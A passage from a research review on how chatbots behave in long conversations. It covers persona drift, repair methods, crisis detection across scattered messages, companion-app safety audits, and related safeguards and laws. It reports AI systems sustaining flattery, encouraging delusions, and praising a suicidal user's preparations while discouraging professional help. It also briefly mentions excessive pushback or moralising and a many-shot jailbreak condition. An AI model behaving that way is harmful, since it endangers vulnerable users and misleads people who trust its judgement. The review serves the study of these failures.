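where b(x) is the probability that the user wants flight x, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if the flight meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The score is therefore the total probability of the flights that the constraint rules out. It is 0.19/0.28 = 0.68 for the time constraint and 0.10/0.28 = 0.36 for the direct-flight constraint. The scores add up to more than 1 because both constraints could be wrong.

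If the highest score is low, the assistant keeps everything and carries on. If it is very high, the software drops the constraint without asking the user. If it falls in between, the assistant asks the user to confirm, which takes one more exchange but avoids discarding a correct constraint.

Morosini and colleagues tested this in a game of twenty questions in which Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to find the answer with Loci, 20.2 when it simply checked its constraints with the user, starting with the latest, and 41.8 when it started over. Starting over also discards all the correct information, and the model can repeat the same mistake.

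Restarting did much better in dialogues about tasks such as finding a cheap hotel, where one question was enough to recover a lost detail. It took 3.2 further interactions, compared with 2.6 for Loci. Always dropping the most suspicious constraint, without checking it, did better still. So whether deletion is a good repair depends on how hard it is to recover the deleted information.

Asking the model to find its own mistake worked poorly. Recovery took 41% fewer interactions with Loci's ranking of likely misreadings than with Llama's ranking of its own. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misreading may also distort the model's diagnosis, and recommend a separate system for repairs. In Shnaidman's comparison, self-checking restored only 3 of 14 pairs.

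Loci can handle several mistakes at once, which matters because Li and colleagues often found no single reply where a conversation went wrong in their editing experiments. In a version of the game with planted mistakes, at the highest error rate, Loci ranked a real mistake first in 74% of failed games, compared with 63% for a simpler method that assumes only one mistake.

The method needs a complete list of what the user might want and a clear sign that something has gone wrong. Such a list would be hard to write for a friendship or an unfinished story. And a user who enjoys being flattered, or who shares a delusion with the chatbot, may never reject a reply, so the repair would never start.

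### Reminding a model of its character

If a character has faded, the conversation may contain nothing false to remove. A reminder puts the character's description back near the end of the conversation. Leins and colleagues found that reminders slow drift without stopping it, and they also used their 1,200 conversations to test when to send a reminder and what it should contain. The models played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day, and four judge models rated the visible symptoms every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54.

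Some conversations got three reminders at fixed points. In others, the software sent a reminder only when the ratings had moved at least about 4.3 points from their first value. Waiting for drift gave no overall advantage, and it typically took four or five reminders instead of three. Such a rule sends a reminder only after the character has already slipped. Leins and colleagues point out that their result applies to this threshold, and a better one might help more.

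The content of the reminder made a bigger difference. Re-sending the full character description worked somewhat better than two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, which had no statistically significant effect for characters with moderate symptoms. The most effective reminder was a tailored instruction from a separate model, which read the last four turns and the ratings, then wrote two to four sentences about what the character was showing too much or too little of. This reduced the rate of drift by 87%, more than twice as much as the full description did.

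In points, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 without reminders, from about 26 to 13 with the full description, and from 26.6 to 18.9 with tailored instructions. Even with the best method, then, the rating of visible symptoms fell by more than a quarter, partly because it had already dropped before the first reminder. The 87% may also overstate the method's success, because the model that wrote the instructions used the same 18-item checklist as the judges and could include exactly the symptoms that would raise the score.

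Each reminder was in the model's input for only one reply, and its effect seems to have been brief. On average, ratings rose by 0.8 points over intervals that included the full description and fell by 5.2 over those without it, although the second figure includes the steep early decline before any reminders. Leaving the reminders in the history might prolong their effect, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

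Reminders are suitable when an instruction has lost influence, but another instruction may not be enough when the history contains strong examples of the wrong behaviour. Shnaidman's system-prompt warning, itself a new instruction, restored only 2 of 14 pairs.

### Can newer models change course by themselves?

Companies that control a model can also use activation capping or train the model to respond better. So far, researchers have tested activation capping only when it was applied from the first message. Anthropic has recently reported how well its models handle long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

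Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a test in which another model plays a user at risk. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of the conversations (±14 percentage points). The system prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, raised this to 94% (±7). Claude Opus 5 scored 69% and 90%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published later that month, describes that model's mental health results as comparable.

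Instructions at the start of a conversation can make a large difference throughout it, even though their influence may fade. When Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai system prompt. Developers who use either model without a similar prompt don't get that protection.

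These tests mostly show whether a model keeps a conversation from going wrong, not whether it could rescue one that already had. Anthropic tested rescue directly on its models from late 2025 with a prefill test, in which a newer model has to continue a conversation that older Claude models began. The conversations were real ones that users had shared through a feedback button, and in them users had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. The older models had sometimes replied badly.

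| Model | Suicide and self-harm, simulated from the start | Suicide and self-harm, prefill test | Sycophancy, prefill test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 86% | 91% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 73% | 16.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Not given | Not given | 37% |
| Opus 4.1 | 56% | 36% | Not given |

The first two columns show how often the model responded appropriately, and the last shows how often it corrected course. None of these tests used a system prompt.

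Opus 4.5's score of 91% shows that a bad history doesn't have to determine the next reply, at least on a subject where companies train their models carefully. The older Opus 4.1 did much worse on the inherited conversations than on the simulated ones, while Opus 4.5 did slightly better on the inherited ones. Opus 4.5 may be less influenced by the history, but the two tests used different conversations, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Fable 5.1's lower score doesn't show that newer models have become worse than Opus 4.5, because Anthropic regularly revises its tests.

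The table's crisis and sycophancy scores aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Opus 4.5 recovers from a mishandled crisis nine times as often as from flattery. For the sycophancy test, Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those with inappropriate replies, so some may have contained little or nothing to correct. If only a fifth contained real flattery, for example, a model that corrected half of those would score 10%. The tests also count different things. A model can respond well to a suicidal user without taking back anything in the earlier replies, whereas correcting course after flattery means changing the tone or withdrawing the praise.

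Comparing models within the sycophancy test is safer, and the differences there are large. Anthropic attributes them to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which could feel excessive to users in testing. It then reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5, and thinks this probably explains that model's low score.

Yet Opus 4.5 did very well when it had written all of the assistant's replies itself. In simulated conversations with dozens of exchanges, all three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouraging delusions. So a model can be good at not starting to flatter someone but poor at stopping once the history is full of flattery. This matters when a company moves an existing conversation to a new model, because the new model inherits replies it would not have written.

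Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, showed a similar split. Anthropic reports that it was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though its replies were slightly more often excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It was also slightly more susceptible to prefilled text. The prefill result comes from Anthropic's general alignment tests and may not apply to flattery in particular, but it is another case where a model improved in most respects without getting better at recovering from a bad start.

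## Do models miss a person in crisis when the conversation is long?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a case where ChatGPT correctly gives a hotline to a user who mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The company said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, but gave no figures for how often this happened or how many messages it took.

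Later tests support part of the statement. Most models respond much worse to distress revealed gradually than to the same distress in a single message, and they get worse at spotting suicidal statements deep in a transcript. But a gap can appear within five exchanges, and the content of a conversation matters as well as its length.

A model can fail a person in crisis during a long conversation in at least three ways. It may not connect signs that the user has scattered across many messages. It may keep to an earlier stance, such as cheerful agreement, after the user's situation has changed. In role-play, it may mistake real distress for fiction. Weakening the influence of earlier turns would help with the second problem but worsen the first, because the model needs the conversation history to connect the signs.

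### Five signs in one message or in five

People who are struggling often mention it in passing while asking for something else. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how models respond to this. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each at a low, medium or high level of concern. Every scenario contains five signs that together should cause concern. In the depression scenarios, for example, the user withdraws from other people, eats and sleeps badly, can't concentrate and has little motivation.

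The rest of the conversation is everyday requests, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. The whole conversation runs for 21 exchanges, which the paper calls turns. In one version, all five signs come in the last message, and in the other they come one at a time, in exchanges 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

A judge model rated each final reply on a five-step scale, from lowest to highest: ignoring the distress, offering only sympathy, gently suggesting support, firmly telling the user to seek help, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers independently chose the step they would expect in each case, and where they differed, the lower one became the standard. Spreading out the signs of distress changed only one worker's expectation, in one scenario.

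The six models were another matter, as more than 7,400 conversations showed.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, together | At least suggested support, spread out | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% | 0.48 |
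| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% | 0.35 |

Cliff's delta compares a random reply to the signs together with a random reply to the signs spread out. It is the probability that the first is stronger minus the probability that it is weaker, so it would be 0 if spreading the signs out made no difference. Claude Opus 5 met the standard more often than Claude Sonnet 5 but has a larger delta, because many of its replies became weaker without falling below the standard. Claude Opus 5 put safety before the task in 92% of conversations with the signs together and in 56% with the signs spread out.

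The results also depend on how strict the standard is. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations with scattered signs, but it met the standard in only 3% because the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios.

Both versions have the same number of exchanges, so the gap comes from spreading the signs across messages, not from length. Role-play doesn't explain the gap either. Wording explains little of it, since the gap remained in all six models when the single message repeated the scattered remarks word for word.

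However, spreading the signs across messages changes two things. The last message contains only one sign, and the history now includes four earlier replies in which the model may not have addressed the others. The model might not be combining the five signs, or failing to address the earlier ones might make it less likely to address the last, which would be carryover. The experiment didn't include a version with only the last sign, which would have shown whether the first four had any effect.

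The scoring covered only the final reply, so a model that firmly told the user to see a doctor in exchange 16 and then just answered the last question would be marked as failing. A reply stronger than the standard counted as a success, which favours models that respond strongly to everything. Peart and colleagues recommend that future tests include harmless remarks, such as a mention of one late night, to identify models that interrupt people without good reason. They ran the models without a system prompt and with reasoning switched off, so consumer apps may behave differently.

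Company guidelines may explain some of the differences between models. According to Peart and colleagues, Anthropic asks Claude to share information that users would want even if they haven't requested it, while OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user or developer has asked for. The experiment can't test this explanation, but researchers could do so by running the same model on the same conversations with two system prompts, one telling it to attend to the user's wellbeing and the other to help only with the request.

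Professionals also misjudge risk. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the final contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, even though many had known risk factors.

### A running chat or a fresh start

A similar loss can appear in a much shorter conversation. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight conversations of five exchanges each, in which the user moves from general distress to acute suicide risk. They wrote four more with severe distress but no suicidal thoughts to check for false alarms. They gave the user's messages to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao (ByteDance's chatbot) in three ways.

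| What the chatbot received | Intervened in time | Had intervened by the third message | Saw suicide risk where there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest message | 41.7% | 4.2% | 11.7% |
| All the user's messages so far, gathered in a new chat | 87.5% | 45.8% | 21.7% |
| The messages one by one in a continuous chat | 50.0% | 4.2% | 18.3% |

To count as intervening in time, a chatbot had to direct the user to suitable real-world help by a deadline that three experts had set for each conversation. It also had to avoid serious errors, such as advising the user to wait.

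In the continuous chat, the chatbots had everything the user had written, but they did just 8.3 percentage points better than when they saw only the latest message. That difference could easily be due to chance. Gathering the messages raised the rate by 37.5 points over the continuous chat (95% confidence interval 25 to 50).

Most of that gap came from Doubao, which intervened in time in seven fewer of the eight risk conversations when the chat was continuous than it did on the gathered messages. Gemini intervened in time in three fewer, and ChatGPT in one more. So ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no sign of the problem here, although five exchanges are too few to test what OpenAI said about long conversations.

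The chatbots may have done better on the gathered version because it leaves out their own earlier replies, but it also differs in several other ways. It starts a new chat and puts the user's statements side by side in one message, where they are easier to connect. It also includes a statement that they all came from the same user and an instruction to consider all the information. Any of these differences could have produced the better result, and Liu and colleagues say that they can't isolate the effect of earlier replies with this design. A fairer test would keep the continuous chat and replace the chatbot's replies with neutral ones, much as Li and colleagues did with the word "Acknowledged".

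False alarms were only slightly more common in the gathered version than in the continuous chat. This suggests that the chatbots also got better at telling the cases apart, because if they had only become quicker to suspect suicide, false alarms should have risen along with timely interventions. The inference is weak, though, because there were only four control conversations.

### Deeper into a transcript

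Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, varied length directly. They took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some with suicidal thoughts and some without, and inserted them after 0 to 200 turns of psychotherapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then had to say whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The score was F1:

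F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of suicidal statements correctly identified, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of misses. Someone who catches 86 of 100 suicidal statements and raises 14 false alarms scores 172/200, or 0.86. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and after 200 turns.

Scores fell as conversations got longer in every model family. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. Eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed the clinicians at 200 turns. The F1 score combines misses with false alarms, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model overlooked more people.

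The researchers tested twelve of the best models on up to 1,500 turns and found that the changes depended on what the earlier conversation contained, not on length alone. Adversarial material did the most damage. Repeating the task instructions in therapy conversations raised F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered 89% of the loss. It recovered only 38% in the adversarial condition, labelled MSJ (probably short for many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a long run of bad examples).

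OpenAI's statement left open whether long conversations weaken instructions or gain a stronger influence of their own, and these figures bear on that question. In therapy conversations, most of the loss seems to come from the instructions losing influence, since repeating them largely fixes it. In the adversarial condition, the history still affects the model even when the instructions have just been repeated. The comparison with OpenAI's claim is loose, however, because Kalinich and colleagues repeated an instruction in the prompt, while OpenAI was describing the effects of safety training.

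The task is also easier than noticing a crisis in the middle of something else, because the models were looking specifically for suicidal thoughts. They were reading other people's conversations and had no earlier replies of their own, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model keeps to its earlier stance.

### Keeping to an earlier stance

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether one bad reply leads to others by rewriting bad replies and letting the conversations continue. This was part of an audit of 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model played users with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or getting permission for something risky. The conversations lasted up to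 ten exchanges, and a judge model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

Replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: concern about the replies stayed low, built up gradually, rose after the first exchange and remained high, or rose and then fell. These patterns are a convenient description, not evidence of four natural types, because the sorting method, k-means clustering, produces however many groups researchers ask for.

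The upward trend is partly due to the set-up. The simulated users were told to draw out a safety failure and could end the conversation once they got one. A real person in distress might push less hard, or might continue for much longer than ten exchanges.

The rewriting experiment tests cause and effect more directly. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 with a calmer version, then continued the conversation and compared it with a continuation that kept the original reply. Over the next five exchanges, replies after the calmer version scored about 0.4 points lower, with no clear sign that the difference was shrinking.

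This is good evidence that one reply can affect several later ones, but the effect is small on a ten-point scale. Some of it may also have causes other than the chatbot staying consistent with its earlier replies. The simulated user presumably responded to the calmer reply and may have become easier to help. The judge also read the earlier conversation when it rated the later replies, so an alarming reply in the history could have led it to give lower ratings.

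The chatbots' replies also still depended heavily on the latest user message. When the researchers instead wrote a calmer version of the user message that immediately preceded the concerning reply, the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest user message predicts most of a model's position on the Assistant Axis. Anthropic's prefill tests also suggest that some recent models can respond well to a suicidal user even after poor earlier replies.

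Newer chatbots generally did better in the audit than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, and GPT-5 came next with 3.02. Because Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 itself, had played the user and the judge, the researchers repeated the Sonnet test with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's average rose to 1.9, which is still low, but its exact score depends on which model plays the user and judge.

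### Taking real distress for fiction

In the invented case from the opening section, a user who has been playing Elena writes "I don't see the point any more", and the model has to work out whether the user is speaking as Elena or as themselves. A model can also mistake a sincere statement for play outside role-play. OpenAI's 2025 statement describes someone who says enthusiastically that they can drive around the clock because they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may fail to recognise the danger or may "infer play", and could then reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

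Companion apps make the mistake easier because the chatbot is already playing a character when the person arrives. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two such apps, Replika and Character.AI, with four general assistants in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. On Character.AI, it tested three characters: a best friend, a bullying cheerleader and a therapist. A model played the users, six people from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were already planning to act on them.

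The table gives the share of conversations with at least five harmful behaviours, such as discouraging professional help or agreeing that others would be better off without the person.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
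| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps pointed to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 17.9% of those about plans. The general assistants did so in 82.9% and 96.7%.

Some of the Character.AI replies read like passages from a novel. When the widow disclosed that she had made preparations, the best-friend character narrated its own feelings in the third person and retold her disclosure as a tender scene. It praised her preparations and never mentioned a crisis service in the whole conversation. In another user's conversation, the platform's content filter interrupted at turn 18, after many turns of explicit planning, but the narration resumed at turn 19.

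These replies seem to turn real distress into a story, but the test can't show that the fictional style caused the harm. Replika's published replies don't use this kind of narration, and some were just as dangerous. Liao and colleagues say their data can't separate the effects of system prompts, training and product design. They also didn't compare early replies with late ones, so the results don't show whether the apps get worse as a conversation gets longer.

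The assigned character did affect the kind of harm. With users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the bullying cheerleader shamed the user 4.6 times per conversation on average, while the best friend almost never did. With users who had a plan, the best friend validated harmful beliefs roughly twice as often as the cheerleader. A kind character can therefore also be dangerous, especially if it treats agreement as part of being a good friend.

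All of these counts come from one judge model, GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but not the judge's scores. The large differences between products probably don't depend on the choice of judge, but small ones might.

The simulated users in this test spoke as themselves. Much less is known about people who express distress through a character. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) found that young people on Character.AI have "comfort characters" who reassure them, but that some also enjoy painful stories. One described a character as "very angst, hurt, no comfort kind of thing". The researchers say it is still unclear whether the comfort these characters offer is healthy support or delays needed help.

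A despairing scene is therefore weak evidence of a crisis, but users can have real feelings about a scene they know is fictional. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a model had classified as relevant to teenagers. Users who knew that their companion was artificial still described guilt, grief and distress. People who post about such relationships aren't typical of all users, so we can't estimate from these posts how common this is.

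None of these studies compared how a model responds, after a long shared story, to distress in a character's lines and to the same distress when the user expresses it as their own. In related work, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models in character refused harmful requests more often as a dialogue grew longer, but refusing a request is different from noticing that the user now feels the despair they had been writing for a character.

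### Noticing a crisis without helping

A model can recognise a crisis and still respond badly. In the companion-platform test, Grok 4.3 fully recognised the user's risk in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of all its conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours. In one, it recognised that the widow wished to die, told her the thought was honest and not bad, and offered to be there at any hour instead of suggesting a doctor.

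Less extreme failures are common among leading models. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still omitted at least one specific step towards help, such as naming the right crisis service. Most of these replies did offer the user some route to support.

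Models scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on those with a single message. This gap is far smaller than most in Peart and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because every conversation here is about suicide or self-harm and the signs aren't hidden among recipes. The two groups also contain different scenarios, so the number of turns may not be the cause. The researchers decline to explain the gap because clinicians' labels for individual turns were too unreliable.

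A model may also notice the signs and pull back. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of suicide risk. They consider this contrary to good clinical practice because a person who has just opened up may feel dismissed or abandoned. Peart and colleagues, describing the same research, seem to worry about the opposite, noting that 14% of replies still encouraged the user to keep chatting. Experts may want a chatbot to keep talking long enough to connect the person with help, but not to replace that help, which is hard to measure with a single score.

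### What happens in real conversations?

Simulated crises may make the problem look more or less common than it is. In *K-Bench* (Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated patients and 20-turn conversations, many models did well even with a minimal prompt. But 20 turns weren't always enough for a full assessment, particularly when several risks emerged. The researchers want longer and repeated conversations to test whether a model returns to a risk it had set aside.

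*Beyond Simulations* examined real use of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. In 10,000 randomly chosen sessions from September 2025, a judge model flagged 576 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's separate safety classifier had detected 300 of them. Clinicians read the other 276 and confirmed 45. In 42 of those, the chatbot had already given the user a crisis line. The remaining three involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot gave only part of the intended response.

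Three incomplete responses in 10,000 sessions is a much better record than the simulations suggest. But people open Ash to talk about their feelings, so they may state their distress more plainly than someone who mentions it while asking for help with dinner. The count also leaves out any case the judge model missed. Because the count treats each session separately, it would not capture a decline visible only over several weeks. Morrin and colleagues point out that people can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others even when no single reply looks unsafe.

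## How should a safeguard step in during a long conversation?

In the most promising designs, something other than the chat model decides when to step in, and the safeguard then changes either what the model reads or who replies. Most safeguards in use have only one of these two features. There is little evidence on how well existing safeguards work in long conversations, and much of it comes from the companies that run them. The evidence is especially weak for reminders at fixed intervals, which several American states now require.

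Earlier turns can mislead a model, so it matters whether a safeguard also depends on them. It can depend on them both when the decision to intervene is made and when the model writes its next reply.

| Safeguard | What decides when to act | What produces the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reminder to the user | A clock | Same model, same history |
| Reminder to the model | A turn count or a separate check | Same model, same history plus the reminder |
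| Classifier with a crisis banner | A separate model | Same model, same history |
| Switching models | A separate router | New model, same history |
| Safety note carried into a later chat | A separate model | Same model, new history plus the note |
| Fresh start | The user or the app | Same model, no history |
| Ending the chat | The chat model, in Anthropic's version | Nothing |
| Handover to a person | Software, often with human reviewers | A person, if one responds |

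A safeguard that ignores the conversation history also loses the information in it. For example, one that runs on a timer steps in the same way whether the user is upset about a recipe or about their life.

### Do reminders at fixed intervals work?

New York requires operators of AI companions to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025, reproduced by Public.Law). Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not give the opening notice more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires notices every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, and these notices must also suggest taking a break.

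Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that Washington's shorter interval may protect minors better, but companies may have to run different schedules for different ages. Neither the New York rule nor the California law gives a reason for choosing three hours.

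Some evidence supports sending the model reminders at fixed intervals. In experiments by Leins and colleagues, these reminders slowed a character's drift about as well as reminders sent only after drift appeared. But a reminder leaves the earlier turns in place, and it may work worst when those turns are causing the problem. Kalinich and colleagues found that repeating the instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy in therapy transcripts, but much less after adversarial material.

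These results don't show whether it helps to tell a person that they are talking to software, but there are good reasons to doubt that it helps much. Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, so a notice every three hours could have appeared at most about 100 times. But he already knew that he was talking to a chatbot, and his false belief was about mathematics. In posts analysed by Namvarpour and colleagues, teenagers who knew that their companion was artificial still described grief and distress.

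A notice every three hours may also come too late in a crisis. Models missed scattered signs of distress within 21 exchanges, which would take 42 minutes at two minutes each. A suggestion to take a break makes more sense for someone who has stopped sleeping, but a timed notice has the same wording at any hour. The evidence therefore doesn't show that notices at fixed intervals protect users, or that they harm them.

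### A classifier outside the conversation

The mental health chatbot Ash has two layers of protection. Its chat model responds to risk in the conversation itself, while a separate classifier reads the user's messages. According to *Beyond Simulations*, the classifier has no access to the chat model's replies or internal state. A fast first stage flags messages that might indicate risk, and a slower language model checks them. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chat model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

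Bad replies from the chat model can therefore affect this classifier only indirectly, by influencing what users write next.

The study covered the 10,000 conversations from September 2025 described earlier and another 10,000 from December. Across both months, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the judge model had flagged and the classifier had missed. The chat model had offered crisis resources in 77 of these cases, and the users in the other three got none.

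The classifier's miss rate depends on how many real cases it caught, as well as the 80 it missed. It detected 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged, but clinicians didn't check those. If all 456 were real, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or about 15%. False alarms among the 456 would make the true miss rate higher, and real cases that only the classifier flagged would make it lower. The researchers also used a stricter threshold for the judge in December, so they may have overlooked some misses from that month.

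The paper reports a much smaller failure rate of 0.38%, which is the three failures divided by all 800 conversations the judge flagged. But clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in at least 264 of those conversations, so 0.38% isn't the chance that a person at risk gets no help.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six with suicidal thoughts or self-injury. All six users had received crisis resources. The paper derives from this an upper limit of 0.5% on failures across all conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved any risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean that about half of the people at risk received no crisis resources. The six successes are encouraging but too few to rule that out.

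Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the sample includes only users who agreed to share their data for research. Even so, the study shows why two layers are better than one. One user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and explained it to the chat model. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't react, but the chat model still had the explanation in its history and offered crisis resources.

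A counted failure also doesn't necessarily mean that Ash failed the person. In one of the three, the chatbot calmed a user who wanted to hurt themselves but gave no hotline number, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away.

Anthropic also combines automated detection with a crisis banner in Claude's consumer app. According to its protocol, the banner can appear when a user wants to help someone else, or when a conversation centres on fiction about suicide. The software doesn't have to distinguish Elena's despair from that of the person writing her lines, because the user sees where to get help either way. But someone who writes tragic romances would see the banner often and might stop noticing it. Anthropic gives no error rates in the protocol.

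False alarms are hard to avoid because crises are rare. In the random sample from Ash, the judge model wrongly flagged only 5 of 594 conversations without risk, but those were nearly half of its 11 flags. If a general chatbot used the same judge and one conversation in 1,000 involved a real risk, the judge would raise about 840 false alarms for every 100 real cases, and only one flag in nine would be right. That error rate might be acceptable if a flag only displayed a banner, but not if it led to a call to the user's parents.

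A banner also doesn't change the next reply. In one conversation described by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI's filter interrupted a story about a user's suicide plans, and the narration resumed a turn later. Ash's closer monitoring after an alert is meant to address this, but the study reports no separate results for it.

### What the law requires in a crisis

The crisis rules in New York and California depend on what the user expresses. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars anyone from operating an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When the system detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service. California requires a similar protocol, which must also prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal or self-harm content. Operators there must publish the protocol on their websites.

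These rules fit a user who says outright that they want to die. They fit less well when someone mentions over an evening that they aren't eating, can't concentrate and have stopped seeing friends, because such remarks might not count as an expression of suicidal thoughts. Neither law covers how the chatbot should continue the conversation after the referral, when its earlier replies are still in the history.

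From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. A high number could mean that many users were in danger or that the classifier was oversensitive. The reports won't have to include missed cases, false alarms or how long a conversation lasted before the referral, so they won't show whether the safeguards act in time.

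The two states enforce their rules differently. In New York, the attorney general can act against an operator, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. California lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Changing the model or its input

OpenAI has used a router that moves sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a different model. According to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI first sent these parts to reasoning models. For people using GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, it later sent them to GPT-5 Instant instead, to provide helpful replies more quickly. Mental health experts guided the change, but the document gives no figures on how well it works.

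The router, not the chat model, decides whether to intervene. The new model presumably still sees the old model's replies, since it has to continue the same conversation, so whether switching helps depends on how well the new model can change course after a bad start. In Anthropic's prefill tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to inherited conversations about suicide and self-harm about twice as often as Opus 4.1, which suggests that models differ greatly in this ability.

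Switching models can also change the voice. MiniMax's users complained when a new model took over characters they had known for a long time. The change may hardly matter to someone who has asked for a recipe, but a person who has just confided in a companion may take it as a rejection.

Another approach is to pass on facts from the earlier conversation without the conversation itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

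Suppose a user says in one chat that they want to die and in another asks about a medicine, a question that may look harmless on its own. A note about the first chat lets ChatGPT connect the two without rereading that chat, including any flattery or despair in its own replies. The note can still be wrong, because a model wrote it from that same chat, but it gives ChatGPT far less to imitate in its next reply.

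OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult, in which the risk became clear only gradually. It reported how much the rate of safe responses improved, but not the rates before and after. If the reported improvements are relative increases, we can still work out the highest possible starting rate, because the final rate can't exceed 100%. For example, a rate that rose by 50% can't have started above 67%.

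| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
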